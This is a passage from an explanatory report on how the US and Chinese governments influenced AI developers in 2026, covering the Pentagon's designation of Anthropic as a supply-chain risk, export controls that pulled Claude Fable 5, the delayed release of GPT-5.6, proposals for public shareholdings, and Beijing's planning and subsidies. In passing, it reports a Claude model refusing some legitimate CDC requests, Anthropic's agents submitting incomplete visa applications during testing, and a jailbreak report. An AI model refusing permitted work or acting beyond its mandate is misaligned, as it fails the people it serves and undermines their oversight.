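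The wording of the second statute helped the Pentagon. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute covers the risk that "any person", with no mention of an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

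The majority's concern about future models was reasonable. Training affects what a model will do, and in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A department in an unresolved dispute with a supplier might fairly worry about the supplier's next product. But developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, so on this reading of the statute almost any developer could qualify as a supply chain risk, and the statute would hardly limit the Pentagon's choice of target.

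The two rulings can both be correct as readings of two different statutes, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because the majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably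 agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In the meantime, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the department. Civilian agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can use it for their other work.

### How other companies responded

On 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI. Amodei attacked the deal in a memo to his staff that day, calling the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". The news site The Information later published the memo. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a competitor. Lin's ruling does not set out OpenAI's terms, so it does not show whether OpenAI accepted exactly what Anthropic had refused.

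Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. He was bargaining and may have exaggerated, but the OpenAI deal suggests that he had at least one alternative ready.

Many people in the industry still sided with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a supporting brief from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in a personal capacity, and another from four technology trade associations. In the California case, associations of government contractors described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment.

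In October, 17 former national security officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, backed a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they warned developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. This is a prediction, but any company that wants military contracts and has just watched a competitor take one has a real incentive to hesitate.

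### What the pressure achieved

The dispute was about how the military could use a finished model. Lin does not report the Pentagon asking for shares or board seats, claiming Anthropic's chips, or telling its researchers what to work on. The defence contract ended with the state pushing the company away, whereas in *AI 2027* a defence contract gradually brings the state into the running of the leading company. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Washington is about to take charge of AI research.

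The Cairo Review still argues that this kind of dispute makes nationalisation plausible, because the government is likely to harden its position once it cannot do without a model. That may be right, but this dispute did not test it, since Hegseth believed he could replace Claude.

The appeals court's reasoning has some bearing on how models are developed, as well as how they are used. If a refusal trained into a model can count as a security risk, the developer has a reason to train the next model differently. That would give the Pentagon some indirect influence over development, but only at companies that want its business.

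The dispute shows more about the government's ability to punish an AI company than its ability to compel one. The Pentagon badly damaged its relationship with Anthropic and threatened much greater damage to the company's business, but it did not get Claude on its own terms and never used the Defense Production Act. Parts of the government soon wanted to work with Anthropic again. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss collaborating on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Around the same time, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had started using Mythos.

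Anthropic could withstand the consequences of refusing because it had many customers outside government and because a judge suspended the widest bans within four weeks. If the Washington ruling stands, refusal will be riskier for the next company, since being open about its terms and acting in good faith will not protect it from exclusion.

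## Washington's role in AI releases and ownership in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the terms for one customer. In June 2026 the Trump administration began to affect what every customer could use, by forcing Anthropic's newest models off the market and persuading OpenAI to hold back a launch. That month officials were also discussing public shareholdings in AI companies. In the autumn the president added a voluntary safety accord and a task force. Neither restricting releases nor owning shares necessarily lets the government direct research.

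### Voluntary review before release

Federal testing of frontier models began before June. On 5 May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026). Later that month the White House invited leading AI executives to the signing of an executive order on AI, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

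The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer can also help the government choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first.

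The test is only about hacking. A model that was useless to hackers but could help somebody design a pathogen would not be covered.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them. However, federal agencies can still require one under their existing legal powers, which another section preserves. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence.

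### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had launched two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for selected users. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even a foreign employee of Anthropic working in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

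According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause was reportedly a tip from Amazon. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, writes that Amazon had given the administration a report on a "jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards.

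Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger. As the company understood it, the jailbreak essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also pointed out that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Taking part in a voluntary review did not protect the company from a later compulsory order.

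Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary for export controls, denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global reports that he pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the evaluation. He also said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A single department was therefore able to withdraw a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use.

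Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak trivial, but outsiders could check its claim that other models could find the same flaws. The company also says the government had given it only verbal evidence.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions of export law. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the risk of military use had some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the second provision against every foreigner. Just Security similarly notes that the government often sends companies export-control letters, usually about particular foreign customers, but had never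 sent one this broad.

It is also unclear whether someone in Toronto who queries an American model has received an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated the remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress in June 2026, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

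Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the department's theory "a considerable stretch", because a user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code. The department could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on huge numbers of those answers, which is called distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States still exempt that version.

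An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The department can therefore threaten another developer with the same power, and that developer would have to guess how a judge would rule.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026) reports that he based this decision on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Bove (2026) reports that he also mentioned two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

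In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, DW reports. It also offered government partners wider access to models before release, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government thus obtained more of the pre-release testing that the June order called voluntary, after 18 days in which Anthropic could not sell its best models.

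Even so, in its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published ten days earlier, proposes a weaker power. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

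### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) confirms that the government asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It says OpenAI will start with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service.

Sam Altman described a stricter procedure than sharing a list of partners. He told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. In public, he wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Both remarks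 suggest that officials had something close to a veto over individual customers.

The restriction lasted 13 days. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad launch.

OpenAI mentions no legal order in its post. It calls the limited preview the "strongest path to broader availability" and says that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Fable was still offline when OpenAI wrote this, so the company had good reason to think that refusing might have worse consequences than a short delay. It may also have shared some of the officials' worries, since it considered GPT-5.6 Sol its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not report that the government asked for any change to the model itself.

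The administration then tried to formalise the procedure. On 4 August it showed a draft of the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

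The government has some reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to score just below the threshold. But that hardly justifies keeping the procedure secret. A small developer cannot plan a launch without knowing whether the government will want to see its model first, or whether its competitors are among the trusted partners.

### Proposals for public shareholdings

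The proposals for public shareholdings were mainly about giving the public a share of the profits, which restrictions on releases do not do. On 5 June Trump confirmed that officials were considering ways to give "pieces" of the AI companies to the American public. According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, and the returns might pay for a dividend to American households.

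In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting each leading AI company give the US government 5 per cent of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a stake of 50 per cent. Trump said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on some of the economics, but stakes of 5 and 50 per cent would have very different effects on control.

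The nearest model for Altman's plan is the government's stake in Intel, which gives it little power over the company. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It received the shares in exchange for grants, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department extended that approach to quantum computing, with about $2 billion for IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies. Under Altman's plan, however, OpenAI would give its shares away without getting a grant.

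| Arrangement | Share of the company | Who would hold the shares | Say in company decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | About 10% | US government | No board seat; votes with the board on most matters |
| Altman's proposal | 5% | Public fund | Not specified |
| Sanders's proposal | 50% | US government | Public vote on how the company behaves |
| Anthropic's fund | 5%, perhaps rising | Fund created by Anthropic | None for the state |

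A government with half of the votes in a company could block anything that needs a majority. Suppose instead that the imaginary developer Larkfield, worth $1 trillion, gives a public fund 5 per cent of its shares, without votes. The fund's holding is worth $50 billion. If Larkfield pays out $10 billion in dividends, the fund receives $500 million, or less than $4 for each of the roughly 130 million American households.

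The state can then decide how to spend that money and, if the terms allow, when to sell the shares. It has no vote when Larkfield chooses its directors, and it cannot use the shares to choose the next model, refuse a military contract or delay a release. Larkfield's board could even pay no dividend and spend all the profit on chips.

If the state's 5 per cent of shares carried votes, they would affect the outcome only when the other owners were closely divided, which would not happen in an ordinary year. For example, if the other owners split 48 per cent to 47 per cent, the state's votes would decide the result.

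Even without voting rights, the stake would give officials a reason to be lenient with Larkfield, since holding back its next model might reduce the value of the public's shares. The same objection applies to government shareholdings in general.

### Anthropic's own fund

In October 2026 Anthropic offered another way of sharing the gains. It promised 5 per cent of its shares to a "public benefit fund", subject to shareholder approval, The National reports. The board may add another 2 per cent of the shares for every 50 per cent that the company's value rises above a baseline. If Anthropic reached one and a half times the baseline, the fund could hold 7 per cent. The money could go to charities or directly to particular groups of people, and one area of focus is AI's effect on jobs.

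The government gets no shares, and so no votes or dividends. The fund is similar in size to Altman's proposal but leaves the state out, which may make it harder for politicians to argue that the public needs a shareholding to benefit from AI. But the extra shares depend on Anthropic's board, and households have no enforceable claim on the fund. Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, which would also bypass the government. He promised one share of his company SpaceX to "every kid in America".

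### The accord and the task forces

The administration's main attempt at supervision so far is a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on 29 September. It encourages each company to monitor its models during training with "robust internal controls" and to give an internal team the power to make sure those controls work. It also calls for an independent external auditor and an independent committee to receive the team's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

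These four terms concern training as well as release, so the accord covers more of a company's work than the June order does. But the company arranges all four itself. According to The National, the reports go to the company's own committee and the government has no part in choosing the auditor. A developer that signed the accord and then ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but the accord sets no penalty.

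On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he had started to call super intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Hindustan Times, citing media accounts of its charter, lists three vice chairs under Clayton: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also a member, so he and Michael, two of Anthropic's main opponents in its dispute with the Pentagon, now help shape policy for the whole industry.

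Under its charter, the Force is reportedly meant to examine risks to areas including banks, energy, transport, farming and the water supply. It has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. The report is supposed to cover both standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The Force can recommend rules, but its reported duties do not include making them.

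The proposal most likely to bind the companies is a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Clayton supported stricter reporting in an interview on 17 October, after news that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. MeriTalk (2026) quotes him as saying that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He also said he did not want to hold people back from developing the technology. A reporting duty would be one of the weaker forms of state control, much weaker than a licensing requirement.

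The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. It targets foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in fraud who might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Much of this work is ordinary law enforcement and follows from the June order, which directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for hacking. The task force protects developers' technology and gives the department no new power over their research.

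### Little direction of research

These measures gave the government real control over releases but very little over research. For 18 days it decided who could use Anthropic's best models, and for 13 days it had a large influence over who could use OpenAI's. The letter to Anthropic is the clearest evidence from 2026 for the forecast of soft nationalisation, because the company could not refuse it. But officials did not tell either company which model to train next, nor did they take its chips or move its researchers.

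The reviews may still influence research indirectly. If a model's strong hacking skills delay its launch, the developer has a reason to spend more on safeguards or to leave some of those skills out of its public models. The reviews could also encourage developers to build these skills, since the government and its trusted partners may want them to defend their own networks. Neither company has said that it changed its research plans because of the reviews.

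Trump's public position also counts against the idea that Washington is taking charge. His June order says that the United States refuses "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to The National, he has called fears about AI a "hoax" and argues that regulation would put the country at a disadvantage against China. The Commerce Department shut down Fable ten days after he signed the order, so these statements don't reliably predict how his officials will treat a particular release. They are better evidence of his intentions for AI development as a whole, which none of the measures tried to slow.

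However, a president who refuses to slow AI down might still want to direct it. Trump's fear of losing to China makes a pause unlikely, but it could one day become an argument for the kind of joint management described in AI 2027.

Congress could change this balance after the Democrats' victory in the midterms. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Engadget expects the new majorities to investigate technology companies' dealings with the administration. The proposed power to halt catastrophically risky models would give the government a clear legal basis for the action it took against Fable on doubtful legal grounds. Trump could veto a bill granting that power, and the bill too would apply to the release of models rather than to decisions about what to build.

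## China's state planning and funding of AI

China's government has tried for years to shape what AI companies build, which the US government hardly attempted in 2026. It seldom orders a company to make a particular model. Instead, leaders in Beijing set goals, and ministries, provinces and cities compete to meet them with investment, cheap computing power and government contracts.

### From Beijing to the provinces

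China's 2017 AI plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and put the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains that the plan needed no new funding mechanism because it directed government venture capital funds, which China had had since 2005, toward AI. Officials set up an average of 238 new funds a year between 2013 and 2018. Many of the funds were in inland regions that private investors ignored.

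AI Plus (or "AI+") is the government's programme for using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry that gave no ministry a specific task. The programme became more specific a month later, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 (Johnson, 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*).

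The five-year plan for 2026–2030 followed in early 2026. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. The new plan includes a national network for sharing computing power, government purchases of computing services, and support for companies that rent out compute. It also encourages researchers to "explore" AGI.

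Chinese ministries turn the state's AI goals into rules and budgets, and they compete for the work. The state planning agency was the second of seven bodies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the internet regulator. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as an indication of influence, because it affects budgets and careers.

Much of the practical work falls to provinces and cities. Liaoning, a province with a heavy industrial base, aims to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Anhui co-hosted a national AGI competition and offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of Shanghai's annual AI conference, says that regional leaders' careers depend on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Mayors therefore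 want AI companies in their own cities, whether or not the country needs more of them.

### One chip in Wuhan

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University study, describes a local programme in detail. In May 2021, Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" with Huawei and the Institute of Automation, a state laboratory under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Wuhan AI Computing Center began operating the same month.

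A single chip in that centre, probably a Huawei one given the partnership, might help to train Zidong Taichu, a model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. The Institute of Automation and Huawei developed the model with Wuhan AI Research, a new laboratory in the same zone. The same chip can then work for local companies and universities. By September 2024 the centre reportedly served 300 companies, and it also hosts software that interprets satellite images. Because the centre belongs to a national computing network, the chip can also process data from the richer coastal provinces.

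The customers then appear in the city's statistics. A local industry association counted 995 "AI enterprises" in Wuhan in 2023, and a provincial newspaper reported more than 1,000 the following year. High counts help officials' careers, so these figures are probably overestimates. Hannas and colleagues report the centre's computing capacity and customers but not its costs.

The Wuhan centre is small by frontier standards. Its capacity was 400 petaflops in September 2024, where one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that *AI 2027* uses as its unit, performs about one petaflop at the precision commonly quoted for AI training. If Wuhan's figure uses the same precision, the centre had the equivalent of about 400 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had nearly a thousand times as much capacity at the end of 2024. A centre of Wuhan's size can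 bring AI to hundreds of local companies, but it could not train a competitor to the largest American models.

Hannas and colleagues think Wuhan matters for AGI because some state-funded scientists there are trying a route that may need less data. An institute led by Peking University is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people in which AI systems are supposed to learn by interacting with their surroundings. The city would also use the simulator to test policies and monitor people's movements. Most of the evidence for the simulator's abilities comes from its developers, so the claim that it could lead to AGI is still speculative, but the programme shows that Chinese state laboratories take AGI seriously as a research goal.

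### How subsidies steer companies

Local governments can also give companies compute directly. At a technology park outside Beijing, the city offers companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of a New York Times report. Electricity subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that run on Chinese AI chips.

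Chinese chips cost more to run than imported ones even when a subsidy halves the price of their electricity. UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that Chinese chips do only 10 to 30 per cent as much computing as imported chips for the same power. They therefore need between three and ten times as much electricity for the same work, which at half price still costs between 1.7 and five times as much as powering imported chips at full price. The chips themselves also cost two to four times as much for the same computing power.

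Government contracts give companies another reason to accept these costs. China's finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper when officials compare bids. If a Chinese supplier offered servers for 110 million yuan and a foreign one offered equivalent servers for 100 million, officials would score the Chinese bid as 88 million and choose it, though the buyer would still pay 110 million.

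Charles Sun argues in DigiChina that the state steers companies by making its preferred options the cheapest, rather than by telling them which models to build or which chips to use. His example is Zhipu, a Beijing model developer that adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final because large public contracts effectively required it. This is the mildest form of state direction, since a company with enough private customers can ignore the incentives.

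### What China spends, and who spends it

Most of the money for China's AI data centres appears to come from companies, although the available estimates count different things. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts capital spending on AI, mainly data centres and chips. A team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, also counts the cost of training and running models, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). State plans are harder to determine. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a planned national data-centre grid that would run mostly on Chinese chips.

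| Source of the figure | Amount | What it counts | Share of US level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 | Capital spending on AI | 15–20% |
| China Finance 40 Forum team, in The Korea Times | $220 billion in 2026 | $160 billion of capital spending, $60 billion for training and running models | About 25% |
| SemiAnalysis, in UDN | About $100 billion in 2026 | All capital spending by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | Not given |
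| Economists cited in enikos.gr | Over $184 billion, 2000–2023 | Investment in AI companies by state-guided funds | Not given |
| Udinmwen | $295 billion | Planned national data-centre grid | Not given |

Rhodium's figure of $139 billion covers 13 listed companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). If so, it omits TikTok's unlisted owner, ByteDance, which is China's biggest user of data centres. Actual private spending may therefore be well above that.

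The estimate for state-guided funds averages less than $8 billion a year, though the figure was surely much higher in the later years. It also leaves out the free compute, cheap electricity and bank loans through which the state supports AI companies. In 2025 the government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions of dollars more, but some of that money may never be spent, and companies must repay any loans. Direct state investment is probably considerably smaller than companies' own spending, with state banks funding an unknown part of the difference.

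China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) reports a government institute's estimate of the size of China's whole AI industry, about $177 billion. The figure measures business activity, and the share that is state money is unknown.

China's total for AI computing power also does not separate state-run centres from private ones. At the end of September 2026 it was 2,592 exaflops, 146 per cent more than a year earlier, a state institute told the Chinese press. Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, a Bulgarian report of the announcement, adds that 52 centres each have more than 10,000 AI chips. One exaflop is a thousand petaflops, so the total would equal about 2.6 million H100s at the precision assumed for Wuhan, or half as many if the institute counts at a lower precision.

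SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracked more than 1,000 data centres in China, expects ByteDance to have about 5.3 gigawatts of capacity in the country by the end of 2026, Alibaba 3.9, Tencent 2.4, Baidu 1.1 and Huawei 1.0. The total of 13.7 gigawatts is more than half of the 24 gigawatts already delivered there. These data centres do ordinary cloud work as well as AI, and ByteDance rents nearly all of its space, but the figures show no state laboratory with capacity close to ByteDance's.

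### Three readings of Beijing's aims

Matthew Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, thinks AGI has become a top priority of China's increasingly centralised planning system. He traces the goal from a phrase about "general" AI models in the 2017 plan, through President Xi Jinping's 2018 call for breakthroughs at the frontier of AI, to the AI Plus guidelines of 2025. His strongest evidence is that the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute for AGI in 2020, and that the city published measures in 2023 covering shared compute, training data and "new paths toward AGI".

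This evidence shows that the state funds AGI research and wants it to succeed, but it is much less clear that AGI is a top priority. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term "AGI" in 2018. He infers much of the later interest from references to large models and intelligent agents, though a government could promote both because they are useful in factories.

Part of the dispute is about translation. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, points out that the Chinese term usually rendered as "AGI" can mean "general-purpose AI". American definitions usually compare AI with human intelligence, while the Chinese term emphasises how many uses a system has. The five-year plan refers to exploring routes towards such systems, but the government's 2026 work report does not mention them. Costigan concludes that Beijing regards AGI as worth pursuing but will not stake everything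 on it.

She and others think wide adoption matters more to Beijing. The New York Times reached a similar conclusion, according to the Greek summary, and linked the priority to China's shrinking and ageing population. The expected use of compute supports this view. Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of the institute that published the exaflop figure, expects running existing models to take up 85 per cent of China's AI computing capacity. That would leave at most 15 per cent for training new ones, though researchers also run models in their experiments.

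Johnson reasonably replies that adoption and frontier research can reinforce each other. Companies that sell AI to factories earn money to train better models. This argument is easier to accept because, according to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese developers generally define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work". The readings differ only when Beijing has to choose, for example between using scarce chips to train one enormous model and using them to run thousands of smaller services.

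Singer and Sheehan think the government has no fixed aim, and that officials loosen controls when China seems technologically weak and tighten them when it seems strong. Officials promoted AI freely from 2017, cracked down on technology companies from 2020, and relaxed again after ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind. In 2023, after companies and scholars objected, regulators softened a draft rule that would have required AI training data and outputs to be true and accurate.

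In early 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a model comparable to the best American ones. Singer and Sheehan expected a stronger economy to make tighter control more likely, but confidence returned while the economy was still weak, so their theory no longer gave a clear prediction. In 2026 the government tightened control even though many AI companies were short of money, and much of the new control concerned leaks of people and technology. This suggests that fear of losing secrets to the United States can produce controls on its own. Singer and Sheehan allowed for this possibility when they wrote that rising geopolitical tension could shift the balance.

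Singer and Sheehan's reading is the best of the three at explaining why policy changes direction, and the adoption reading best fits how compute is expected to be used. Johnson's reading helps correct the idea that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

### Testing for a single national project

Outsiders trying to tell whether China is building a single national AGI project can look for pooled compute, merged research teams, secrecy and restrictions on staff, which such a project would need or probably cause. Official documents are poor evidence either way, because a government could keep the project out of them.

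The new five-year plan continues the National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, sees it as a way to get more out of the chips China already has. The network shares computing power among many customers, whereas a single national project would give one laboratory most of the supply for its own research. The government also has some say over who gets chips. It works with SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to divide up production capacity, and it decides whether companies may buy certain foreign chips. Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* reports one such decision in progress. Despite this partial pooling, companies still use their chips for their own purposes.

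There is little sign that China's AI laboratories are merging their research teams. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and Moonshot still release competing models. The number of models on show at the Shanghai conference has fallen sharply from more than 100 in 2025, but Graylin describes this as consolidation in a crowded market. State media have urged closer cooperation between chipmakers and model developers. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, reports that more than ten chipmakers had hardware ready for a model from the AI company SenseTime on the day of its launch in November. This kind of cooperation between supplier and customer does not require rival laboratories to share their research.

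Secrecy around China's AI is increasing but far from complete. In July Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* adds that officials considered making leaks of AI technology a national-security offence. Later that month the Financial Times reported a proposal to stop foreigners from downloading model weights, according to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026). These were still proposals, and industry was commenting on them.

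Chinese companies continued to publish model weights, and their leaders told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop. He suggests that the leaders may not have known about the plans, that officials may disagree among themselves, or that the restrictions may be narrower than the reports implied. Publishing weights is hard to reconcile with a secret project, though a state could let companies publish their weaker models while keeping the best ones secret.

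The evidence of state control is strongest for restrictions on staff. Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced restrictions on foreign travel. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop people they consider a threat to industrial or technological security from leaving the country.

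China has long imposed similar limits on officials, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, so the main change is that they now also apply to staff at private AI companies. This shows that Beijing regards these staff as strategic assets, but not that they work on one project, because a government can restrict the staff of several competing companies separately.

This test would miss some things. A classified military programme might leave few public traces, and the Wuhan Supercomputing Center, next door to the AI centre, already does national defence work. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, often through partners, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much compute each company has. The travel restrictions are also partly hidden. Capital FM's *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*, a BBC report, notes that people cannot check whether they are on an exit list,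 and many find out only when they apply for documents or try to leave.

A merger of China's leading AI companies would be harder to hide than a small secret project. Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public, and investors would notice if their best researchers left for a state laboratory. The lack of any report of such departures is therefore fairly good evidence that the main companies have not merged, but it is much weaker evidence against a small secret project alongside them.

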